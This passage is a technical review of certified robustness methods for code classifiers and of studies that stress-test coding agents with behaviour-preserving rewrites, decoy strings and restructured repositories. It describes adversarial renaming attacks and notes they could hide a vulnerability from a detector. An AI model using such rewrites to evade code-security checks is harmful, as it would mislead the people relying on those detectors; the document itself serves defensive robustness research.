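Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, worked this out for attacks that change a few pixels of an image. Each copy keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of h and blanks out the rest. Suppose an attacker has changed r pixels. If a copy keeps none of them, it is identical to the copy that the original image would have given, so the classifier must return the same label. The attack can therefore affect only the copies that keep at least one changed pixel,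 and the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

A label with vote share p on the original image has a share of at least p − Δ on the attacked one. If p − Δ is above 0.5, the label keeps its majority however the attacker changes those r pixels. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, keeping 45 pixels per copy certified at least half of the images against any change to eight pixels.

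There are too many possible copies to run them all, so p is an estimate from a random sample, and the certificate holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. The certificate applies only to the vote. *Position* (2025) notes that smoothing in general certifies only the smoothed classifier and leaves the original model as fragile as before.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, applied the method to text by replacing random words with a mask symbol. Hiding 90% of the words certified over half of a set of news articles against any change to five words, but accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% with 40% hidden. On film reviews, hiding 90% of the words made the classifier useless, because the sentiment of a review often depends on one or two words. Stronger certificates generally require hiding more of the input, which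 leaves the classifier less information.

### ENBECOME's vote over renamed programs

Masking random tokens in a program usually breaks its syntax. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, avoid this with a method called ENBECOME, which alters only the names that a program defines. (An earlier system, in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (2023), also renamed identifiers at random, to estimate whether a model had misclassified a program.) ENBECOME needs no training and works in three steps:

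1. It makes 100 copies of the program. In each copy it picks 90% of the names at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, so that `env` might become `enQv`, `enQ` or `nv`. Every occurrence of a name changes in the same way.
2. It runs the classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label.
3. It computes a lower bound on the label's vote share and uses a theorem to find how many names an attacker could change without altering the result.

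The team tested the method on CodeBERT with three attacks. MHM and ALERT rename identifiers, while CODA also changes the program's structure. The table gives percentages, and attack success is averaged over the three attacks. RoPGen is a defence that trains a model on code rewritten in different styles.

| Defence | Defect detection, accuracy | Defect detection, attack success | Clone detection, accuracy | Clone detection, attack success |
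|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86 | 42.43 | 96.72 | 21.51 |
| RoPGen | 63.40 | 21.77 | 97.30 | 5.54 |
| SPACE | 64.23 | 27.29 | 97.05 | 12.47 |
| ENBECOME | 62.15 | 9.74 | 96.72 | 1.33 |

(The paper prints 3.52% for RoPGen's average on clone detection, but its three separate results average 5.54%. It also describes ENBECOME's effect on accuracy in defect detection as a drop of 0.29%, where its table shows a gain.)

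These reductions are large for a method that doesn't change the model's weights. But it makes predictions slower, taking 0.72 seconds for each one in defect detection instead of about 0.01. Part of the reduction may come from the vote giving attackers less information. Many attacks try out changes and keep whichever lowers the model's confidence, and a vote count is less precise than a confidence score. Zeng and colleagues found this effect in their own method. Under one attack on the news articles, accuracy was 55.1% when the masked copies voted, but 42.7% when the method averaged the classifier's raw scores over the copies.

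ENBECOME reports a mean certified radius of 1.63 names on defect detection, where programs average 6.55 names, and 2.39 names on clone detection, where they average 8.20. The 1.63 equals the average for the three smaller models in the next table, which gives results on defect detection under ALERT alone.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Attack success, before and after | Certified radius |
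|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31, 63.10 | 79.11, 25.46 | 1.43 |
| CodeBERT | 61.86, 62.15 | 46.80, 8.74 | 1.85 |
| CodeT5 | 64.20, 63.61 | 77.88, 13.32 | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14, 49.01 | 86.54, 30.04 | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16, 45.75 | 68.74, 28.65 | 1.02 |

StarCoder and CodeLlama are code generators, but here they are used only to predict whether a function has a defect, and their accuracy is about 50%, roughly that of random guessing. Certifying that such a prediction will not change therefore has little value. The results show that the method can run on larger models, but they provide no evidence about the code those models write.

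### Twenty names and a vote share of 0.9

The theorem in ENBECOME states that a label keeps its majority if

p × C(h − r, k) / C(h, k) > 0.5

where h is the number of names in the program and r is the number that the attacker changes. (The full version uses a lower and an upper estimate of p.) The paper uses k for two different quantities. In the description of the sampling, k is the number of names that ENBECOME alters, but in the proof it is the number left unaltered. Only the second meaning gives useful results. With 20 names, of which 18 are altered, setting k = 18 would make the fraction 0.1 for a single changed name, and the method could never certify anything. Since the published radii average more than one name, the calculations must have used the number of unaltered names, here two.

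The next table shows this case for a vote share of 0.9, ignoring estimation error. The last column gives Levine and Feizi's bound, p − Δ, for comparison.

| Names changed | Copies that keep none of them unaltered | ENBECOME's bound | Levine and Feizi's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 of 190 (90.0%) | 0.810 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 153 of 190 (80.5%) | 0.725 | 0.705 |
| 3 | 136 of 190 (71.6%) | 0.644 | 0.616 |
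| 4 | 120 of 190 (63.2%) | 0.568 | 0.532 |
| 5 | 105 of 190 (55.3%) | 0.497 | 0.453 |

Both bounds certify four changed names but not five. Estimation error matters a lot at ENBECOME's usual sample size. If 90 of 100 copies receive the same label, the true share is above about 0.775 with 99.9% confidence, and Levine and Feizi's bound then certifies only two changed names.

The published radii may also be slightly too high. According to the paper, the algorithm raises r until the test fails and returns that value, which would be 5 in this example. The guarantee in the accompanying text covers only fewer than r changes, but the abstract describes the average radius as a number of harmless changes. If the averages use the returned values, they count one name too many for each certified program.

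### Two gaps in the proof

ENBECOME's proof closely follows the one for masking, including the claim that a copy of the original program and a copy of the attacked one are identical if neither keeps a changed name. This is true when the method blanks out names, but not when it edits a few characters. For example, if an attacker renames `env` to `buffer`, a copy of the original might contain `enQv` and a copy of the attacked program `buQffer`. The copies still differ, so the classifier may label them differently.

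The guarantee can fail after a single change. Suppose a simple classifier labels a program "defective" unless some name is longer than 30 characters. If a program has 20 short names, all its copies get the label "defective", and the formula certifies that label against five changes. An attacker then gives one variable a 60-character name. Random insertions and deletions leave that name's length roughly the same, so nearly every copy now gets the label "not defective".

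The other gap affects masking too. ENBECOME multiplies the vote share by the chance that a copy keeps none of the changed names, as if the two were independent, but an attacker will choose the names that matter most to the vote. With 20 names and two kept per copy, as before, there are 190 equally likely choices. Suppose that 133 of them (70%) vote "defective", including all 54 that keep at least one of three particular names. The chance of keeping none of those three is 136/190, or 0.716, so ENBECOME's bound for three changes is 0.7 × 0.716 = 0.501, just enough for a certificate. If the attacker changes those three names and turns all 54 votes, 79 of the 190 still vote "defective", or 42%.

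Zeng and colleagues give a correct version of this step, which uses the vote share among only those copies that keep a changed word. They then approximate this share by the overall vote share, because the two were close in their experiments. However, those experiments averaged over randomly chosen words, so they give little evidence that the approximation holds for words that an attacker picks. Levine and Feizi's subtraction does not require this assumption.

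The first gap is harder to close, because smoothing only works if different inputs lead to overlapping sets of copies. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, describe this as the main job of the random alterations. There are several ways to get the overlap:

- Replace the chosen names with placeholders, which carry no trace of the originals. Levine and Feizi's bound then applies, but the classifier loses information and may need training on such programs.
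- Fill the gaps with plausible names, as *MaskPure* (2024) does with masked words in text. The proof still works if the new names depend only on what the mask left visible.
- Draw replacements from a fixed set of similar names. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, certify text classifiers against synonyms in this way, but the guarantee covers only attackers who stay within the set.
- Delete random tokens. Huang and colleagues use deletion to certify text classifiers against inserted, deleted and substituted tokens.

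The last option could in principle cover dead code, unlike a certificate for renaming. But the certified radius would have to be fairly large, because even a short dead block such as `if False: return 0` adds at least five tokens, and renaming a variable that appears ten times counts as ten substitutions.

ENBECOME's radii are therefore not proved bounds for the character edits it makes. This does not affect the measured fall in attack success, which does not depend on the theorem.

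### From labels to programs

Voting works only when there are few possible answers. Two runs of a code generator rarely produce the same text, so 100 copies of a prompt might give 100 different programs with one vote each. Renaming variables makes this worse, because a vote on the text would count `return i` and `return pos` as different answers even if each is correct for its own copy. Recent smoothing methods for language models, such as *CluCERT* (2025), still define the vote over class labels.

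One solution is to score each program only by whether it passes the tests. Suppose a tool replaces 18 of a prompt's 20 names with placeholders, has the model complete the program, and then restores the names. Levine and Feizi's bound applies directly to the pass rate, so if 90% of the results pass, at least 53% would still pass after any renaming of four names. This would be a worst-case guarantee for a code generator, but it covers only renaming and requires tests that can identify a correct program.

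Sampling is unnecessary if the tool instead replaces all 20 names with placeholders numbered in order of appearance. Every renamed version of the prompt then becomes the same text, so the model's pass rate cannot depend on the names. For renaming, this simple preprocessing step can therefore provide a stronger guarantee than smoothing, and placeholders lowered the models' performance little or not at all in Face/Off's completion test. Placeholders would not help with names that the tool has to leave unchanged, such as those of functions that other files call, or with changes to a program's structure.

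When no tests are available, a developer can run all the generated programs on the same inputs, group those that return the same results, and keep a program from the largest group. This amounts to a vote on behaviour. A certificate would show that renaming cannot change which behaviour wins, though that behaviour could still be wrong.

### Smoothing for generative models

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. The method adds random noise to the image, and a second model, called an oracle, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning. In the experiments, the groups were "harmful" and "harmless", and the certificate covered attempts to get harmful answers by tampering with the image.

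The oracle makes mistakes, so the observed vote share q is not the true share p. If there are two groups and the oracle mislabels answers from each at the same rate ε, then

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, so p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Whenever q is above 0.5 and ε is below 0.5, p is at least as large as q, so a developer can use q as a safe estimate without knowing ε. This does not carry over to programs and tests, because test errors mostly go one way. A weak test suite passes some wrong programs but should not fail correct ones. If 45% of a model's programs are correct and the tests also pass a fifth of the incorrect ones, 56% will pass, and a certificate would wrongly indicate that most of the programs are correct.

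Certification also takes many model runs. For the model LLaVA 1.6, using 100 noisy images gave about half the certified radius of using 10,000. Processing 100 images took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors, and processing 1,000 took about 38 seconds. Seferis and colleagues leave changes to text for future work, since written prompts have no obvious equivalent of random image noise. Random placeholders might serve as noise for variable names, but the description and the structure of the code would still need an equivalent.

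*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) needs no groups, only a measure of distance between outputs. The method generates outputs for many noisy copies of an input and returns one near the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of them. The guarantee limits how far an attack can move this central output. Suppose a ball of radius R around the original central output holds more than half of the outputs under every allowed attack. For any attacked input, the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs then has a radius of at most R and overlaps the first ball, so the two centres are at most 2R apart. The practical version approximates the centre, which raises the limit to 3R.

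The experiments covered images and similar outputs, with noise added to numerical inputs. For code, a certificate that bounds differences in text would be nearly useless, because changing `<` to `<=` alters only one character but can make a program wrong. A better distance would be the share of test inputs on which two programs return different results. This distance satisfies the conditions in the proof, and a bound of 3R = 0.06 would mean that an attack could change the program's result on at most 6% of those inputs. Certifying code this way would still require replacing the numerical noise with random changes to code and redoing the part of the proof that depends on the noise.

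### GenOS and classes of behaviour

*GenOS* (Priami, 2026) models the whole code-writing process, in which a system interprets a prompt as a specification, generates a program, checks it, and accepts or repairs it. Each stage is random, so *GenOS* describes it by the probabilities of its possible outputs. Priami uses the framework to study when one prompt or component can replace another without changing the final output.

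Behaviour classes depend on an "observer", which records certain facts about each program, such as its return values. Two programs belong to the same class if their records match. The completions `return i` and `return pos` belong to the same class once each completes its own function, so GenOS does not penalise a model for using the new name after a variable is renamed. A stricter observer separates more programs. For example, one that also records changes to the input distinguishes a function that sorts a list in place from one that returns a sorted copy.

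GenOS measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, μ and ν, by adding up the differences for each class E and halving the total:

d(μ, ν) = ½ Σ_E |μ(E) − ν(E)|

If a model passes the tests 90% of the time on the original prompt and 84% on a rewritten one, and the only classes are "pass" and "fail", the distance is 0.06. A stage K is compatible if equivalent inputs always give a distance of zero. Otherwise it has a compatibility defect, which is the largest distance (strictly, the supremum) over all pairs of equivalent inputs:

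def(K) = sup over equivalent x and x′ of d(K(x), K(x′))

Priami proves that these defects add up at worst. For a chain of n stages,

final distance ≤ initial distance + def(K_1) + ... + def(K_n)

Suppose rewriting a prompt shifts the probabilities of its possible interpretations by 0.02, and the generating and checking stages have defects of 0.05 and 0.01. The probability of any recorded outcome, such as accepting a program, can then change by at most 0.08. The bound becomes useless for long chains of unreliable steps. For example, twenty model calls with a defect of 0.05 each give a bound of 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway.

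A model that fails on every version of a problem has a defect of zero, so a small defect does not mean the code is good. GenOS treats correctness separately. If the system accepts only programs that a sound checker has proved correct, every accepted program is correct, however much the generator's behaviour varies. Ordinary tests do not give this guarantee because they do not prove programs correct.

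#### How many samples a certificate needs

The probabilities inside a real model are unknown, so an evaluator has to estimate them from repeated runs. With m behaviour classes and M pairs of prompts, every estimated distance is within τ of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of independent runs per input is at least

N = (m² / 2τ²) × ln(4mM / δ)

For two classes, 100 pairs, a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, this is 800 × ln(16,000), or about 7,750 runs per input. If the pairs share no prompts, there are 200 inputs, and the evaluation needs about 1.5 million generated programs. With ten classes, each input needs about 226,000 runs.

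This work would still cover only the 100 pairs. The compatibility defect is defined over every pair of equivalent inputs, and testing some of them cannot show that the rest are no worse. Priami suggests inserting the upper estimate from the tested pairs into the additive bound to get a certificate for the whole system. That is valid only if no other pairs matter or someone proves that the tested pairs include the worst case.

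The published demonstration used six short sorting programs, with the probability of generating each one set by hand rather than measured from a language model. Priami ran the programs on all 121 lists of up to four numbers drawn from −1, 0 and 1. Three equivalent prompts led to the same 60% chance of acceptance, as the theory requires. A fourth prompt, with a 5% chance of being read as a request to sort in place, changed the probabilities of the behaviour classes by 0.0275 and those of the checker's verdicts by 0.005, both below the limit of 0.05. None of a further 20,000 trials with random probabilities violated the bounds. These results confirm that the calculations work as intended, but it is still unknown whether any real code generator has small defects. *GenOS* includes a plan for testing this on HumanEval and MBPP.

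### Worst-case proofs and sampled rewrites

Smoothing and GenOS both rely on random samples. Smoothing uses them only to estimate the vote share for one input, and the proof then covers every allowed change to that input, including changes that nobody has generated. There remains a small chance that the estimate is wrong. In GenOS, by contrast, the sampling result covers only the tested inputs.

A third approach draws rewrites at random and estimates how often the model fails on them. *Lumos* (2025) does this for language models with random prompts, and reports an interval that contains the true success rate with a chosen confidence. Such bounds take comparatively little computation and work for any kind of rewrite, as long as someone can generate it and check the output. If a model handles 300 random rewrites without a failure, its failure rate on rewrites drawn the same way is below about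 1%, with 95% confidence.

However, a low failure rate is a much weaker guarantee than a worst-case proof. If a function has 10^20 possible renamings, a failure rate of 1% leaves 10^18 harmful ones for an attacker to find. Finding no failures in a sample doesn't show that there are none. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, where sampling found no harmful outputs and the standard method could give only zero as a lower bound on their probability, which is true of any model.

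The guarantee a developer needs depends on where the rewrites come from. If someone is trying to hide a vulnerability from a detector, only a worst-case bound rules out a successful renaming. For ordinary differences in coding style, a bound on the average over realistic rewrites is more relevant, and a worst-case bound may be too pessimistic. The average-case bound does not extend to rewrites from a different source than the sample, so the sample has to resemble the code the model will be used on.

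Both kinds of guarantee assume that the rewrites preserve behaviour, which researchers can sometimes prove. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) places the original and rewritten versions of a program in one file and uses the proof checker Lean to confirm that they return the same result on every input. This rules out faulty rewrites but does not predict how a model will respond to valid ones.

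For whole code repositories, researchers have so far relied on sampling. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) draws equivalent variants at random, without feedback from the agent under test, so its results reflect the agent's performance on typical variants, not the worst ones.

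## Trials of coding agents on rewritten repositories

A coding agent has more chances to recover from a confusing rewrite than a model that answers once. The agent is a language model working through a scaffold, which is software that lets it search and edit files and run code over many turns. If it writes `return i` in a function where the rewrite has renamed `i` to `pos`, it can run the function, see the crash and correct the name. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud and colleagues measured how often agents fix real software problems before and after a rewrite of the surrounding repository. The average success rate fell by at most 6.7 percentage points.

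### Fourteen rewrites, three at a time

The team's 14 rewrites fall into five groups.

| Group | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| Conditions | swap `if` and `else` branches; split `if A and B` into nested `if`s; mirror a comparison; put `not not` before a condition |
| Loops | turn a `for` loop into one with an explicit iterator; unroll one round of a `while` loop |
| Operands, names and strings | reorder operands; rename a local variable to a synonym; split a string into two joined parts |
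| Redundant wrappers | put a block inside an `if` that is always true, or inside a `try` that passes on every error |
| Dead code | add a block that never runs, a string that nothing reads, or a method that does nothing |

Mahmud and colleagues relied on their earlier test-suite check of each rewrite in SymPy, sqlfluff and xarray, and did not rerun the tests on every rewritten repository. They reason that if each rewrite preserves behaviour, so does any sequence of them. This reasoning is sound, but a rewrite that changes behaviour only on unusual code could still have broken a repository outside those three, and they would have counted the damage as the agent's failure.

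A random sampler builds each rewritten version, or variant, of a repository in three steps:

1. It picks three of the 14 rewrites.
2. For each one, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It always includes the files that the known solution changes, and never includes test files.
3. It applies the rewrite at 70% of the eligible places in each included file.

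The unread strings and empty methods serve as decoys. A language model picks keywords from the problem description and the sampler puts them in the decoys, so an agent that searches for those words will find the decoys as well as the real code. The sampler should pick at least one of the two decoy rewrites for about 40% of variants. All the rewrites together target a median of 6.9% of lines in one benchmark and 7.7% in the other.

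### One run on each of 20 variants

Of the 54 tasks, 28 come from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, both public benchmarks. An agent receives a repository and a description of a problem, and its solution must make certain failing tests pass without breaking others. The four models were Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each ran in two scaffolds. The mini-SWE agent has only a command line and one growing transcript, while OpenCode divides the work between several agents and gives them separate tools for reading, searching and editing.

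The team tested 16 configurations, each a combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. For every task in a configuration, they ran the agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs.

The team included only tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved once. Both sets of runs came afterwards, so this selection does not create the artificial fall that affects De Koning and colleagues' repair study. It may still slightly favour the originals, at least for Opus, because the original form of a task Opus has solved is more likely to suit it.

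Running each variant only once may look careless, but it gives the best estimate of the average. Let p_V be the probability that the agent solves variant V. Write σ² for the variance of p_V between variants, and ν for the average of p_V(1 − p_V), which measures the randomness of a single run. If R runs are divided into K runs per variant, then

variance of the estimated mean = (Kσ² + ν) / R

The randomness of single runs averages out over all R runs, however they are divided among variants. Differences between variants average out only over the R / K variants, so running a variant more than once wastes part of the budget. Suppose an agent solves half the variants with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. With 20 runs, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is as follows.

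| Variants | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10.2 points |
| 4 | 5 | 13.6 points |
| 1 | 20 | 22.0 points |

All three designs give the right answer on average. But single runs hide how much the variants differ, so the study cannot measure how badly an agent does on its worst variant.

### Small average falls and unstable rankings

The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in six. Chance alone would produce about one such interval in 16, so at least some of the effect is real. The next table shows averages over the four models.

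| Scaffold | Benchmark | Success on original code | Mean fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | Verified | 89.05% | 1.34 points |
| OpenCode | Verified | 81.20% | 1.88 points |
| mini-SWE agent | Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode | Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Opus with the mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The other three models fell by about 0.3 points on average in the same setting. With OpenCode, Opus fell the least of the four on that benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with the mini-SWE agent, the least of any model, but 5.5 with OpenCode, the most. MiniMax instead lost more with the mini-SWE agent (2.7 points) than with OpenCode (0.5).

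Mahmud and colleagues call this a "jagged" frontier and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and workload, not of the model alone. The evidence for an overall fall in success is stronger than the evidence for any particular ranking by robustness. If an agent succeeds in 85% of runs on 28 tasks, the standard error of its mean fall can be as high as 2.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between two models' falls can be as high as 3. MiniMax's change could easily be noise, though Qwen's is harder to dismiss. The variants also seem to have differed between configurations, and the model under test chose the keywords for its own decoys. Rewriting hardly changed the order of the models by tasks solved, and the only two that swapped places were 0.2 points apart before rewriting.

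Three tasks, with falls of 50, 40 and 35 points, account for about two thirds of Opus's average fall of 6.7 points. The 50-point fall occurred in Element Web, a chat client written mostly in TypeScript. The rewriting tool handles only Python, so the rewrites probably never touched the code that the agent had to change. The fall could instead be due to chance or to a change in the hosted model, since the runs on variants came after those on the original. Without this task, Opus's average fall would be about 5.0 points.

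Results for single tasks are generally too noisy to interpret. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration had an interval that excluded zero, which is no more than chance could produce, and some of those were improvements. For example, MiniMax with OpenCode solved one task from the plotting library seaborn 55 percentage points more often after rewriting. The overall direction is clearer, as the solve rate fell in 144 combinations and rose in 79.

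### Extra cost, decoys and reverted rewrites

Rewriting raised token costs more consistently than it lowered success. The cost comparison covers only successful runs, because long failures could distort it. On SWE-bench Verified, token costs rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, they rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with the mini-SWE agent. The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, which means that much of the extra cost came from a higher cost per step. Some of the increase came from reading longer files, since many of the rewrites add lines.

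To see how agents failed, the team read 20 transcripts, most of them chosen for unusual results. They cannot show how common each behaviour is, but several point to a direct effect of the rewrites:

- Opus searched the Open Library repository for a keyword from the problem description and was misled by several decoy strings.
- While working on pytest, Kimi blamed a failing test on a string that the sampler had split. It decided that its own changes were not at fault and submitted an incorrect solution.
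- Opus noticed the complicated always-true conditions in the web browser qutebrowser, spent time working them out, and simplified them in its solution. Extra edits like these give an agent more chances to break something.
- MiniMax checked qutebrowser's history, saw that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before making its changes.

Reverting the rewrite is sensible, but it leaves the agent working on the original code. Reverting was common enough in early trials that Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of files that could contain decoys. Any remaining reverts would mean that the measured falls underestimate those in real projects, where awkward code usually has no clean earlier version to restore.

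Three models got stuck on the same task because its description contradicted one of the project's tests, a problem that had little to do with rewriting. Comparing runs on the rewritten repository with runs on the original can account for such problems, since they affect both.

### Why the falls are smaller than in single-response tests

In many tests of single responses, the reported drops are 20% to 70%. The contrast is partly due to scoring, because those tests often count the worst of several variants, which can lower the score through sampling noise alone, while Mahmud and colleagues report an average.

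Models have also improved. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in short Python programs and made 3,022 rewritten versions. They tested two OpenAI models, Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and the open-weight Qwen 3.8. The table shows how often each model identified the faulty statement.

| Model | Original, no tools | Rewritten, no tools | Rewritten, tools optional | Rewritten, tools encouraged |
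|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Without tools, rewriting lowered Luna 6's score by only 1.5 points and Qwen 3.8's by only 0.9. Daxerer and colleagues cite an earlier study of mostly older models on longer programs, in which the models missed 78% of the faults they had located before the rewrites. Most of the remaining errors came from restructured loops and conditions. In about 70% of the new errors in those programs, the model blamed a condition that began with a double negation. The mistake is understandable because the models were told in the prompt that the program contained an injected bug, and some of the planted faults were extra negations.

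Running the code removed much of the remaining loss, because a model can see from a program's output that a double negation is harmless. Encouraging Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 to use tools removed about 60% of their errors on rewritten programs but multiplied token use by 15 to 27. Making tools optional achieved most of the same gain with fewer tokens. Not all of this gain came from running code, since Luna 6 called no tool in 88% of the optional-tool runs, and the runs without tool calls accounted for about half of its improvement.

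Results on short programs do not carry over directly to repositories, where an agent first has to find the relevant code. The light rewriting in *A Jagged Frontier* matters here. Its renaming rule is especially restrictive and excludes parameters, loop variables and any variable passed to a function, so it would not even rename `i` in `first_negative`.

### Repository-wide names and structure

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested much broader renaming with the mini-SWE agent on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Their software translates the project's own file, class and function names into plausible alternatives before the agent sees them, and translates the agent's commands back. They also reordered definitions within files, rewrote the code near the known solution, and reworded the problem description. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

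| Model | Original | Names changed | Definitions reordered | Nearby code rewritten | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |

Rewriting nearby code lowered performance by 1.2 to 2.8 points, similar to the typical drops in *A Jagged Frontier*, while changing names across the repository lowered it by 6.0 to 7.4 points. With the full set of changes, the agents used more than 80% of their extra actions to explore the repository. In one Django task, the agent produced the same solution as before but took 217 actions instead of 37.

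The agents may have relied on their memory of these well-known projects. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model, and it solved 19 (17.27%) both before and after all the changes. This fits the memory explanation, but a loss proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

Changes to a repository's structure can reduce agents' success even more. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) routed imports through chains of extra files, moved constants into separate data files, and hid the file to be fixed among near-copies. Across eight models, average success fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, although the agents opened nearly three times as many files. On harder tasks built from the same repositories, agents did better when they explored the code and wrote a summary of its structure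 before editing.

Combining changes can also lower success by more than their separate effects suggest. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, rewrote 16 small security puzzles and tested 13 model configurations with tools. Renaming lowered success only from 98.0% to 97.3%, presumably because an agent does not need names to navigate a small program. Inserting redundant loops, conditionals, functions or comments separately left success between 88.5% and 97.0%. Inserting all four together lowered it to 64.0%, whereas multiplying their separate effects would predict about 82%. Agents made nearly twice as many tool calls on the combined versions. Across the whole experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit, so a higher limit might have prevented some.

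*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look for vulnerabilities on code refactored in ways found in real projects' histories. GPT-5.6 Sol's average success rate fell from 63.3% on the original code to 36.8% on the refactored code, compared with 49.7% under standard artificial rewrites. With four times the budget, its success rate was still about 20 points lower on refactored code than on the original. Judging by the percentages, the study probably used only about 20 tasks with three runs each, and the team chose tasks that this model had already solved. Even so, the fall is much larger than in *A Jagged Frontier*, perhaps because these agents received no description of the problem and had to rely entirely on reading the code.

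### What a guided search could add

*A Jagged Frontier* does not isolate the causes of the performance losses it reports. Each variant combines three rewrites, so the averages do not show which one lowered performance. The two scaffolds differ in their tools, instructions and handling of context, so the results do not show why the simpler one lost less. Both benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the original code in training, and the study cannot separate the loss of that familiarity from weaker understanding.

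The sampler chose its rewrites without using the agent's results, so Mahmud and colleagues treat the drops they measured as lower bounds and note that a guided adversary "can only do more damage". An average drop of two points could include a few variants on which the agent nearly always fails, and a guided adversary would search for those.

Such a search would take many runs, because each candidate variant would need to be tested repeatedly. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time fails one run in ten by chance, so a single failure is poor evidence that a variant is harmful. Testing one model in one scaffold already took 2,160 runs without any search. As in adversarial training, the search would also tend to select faulty rewrites, so the team would have to rerun the tests on every variant it kept.
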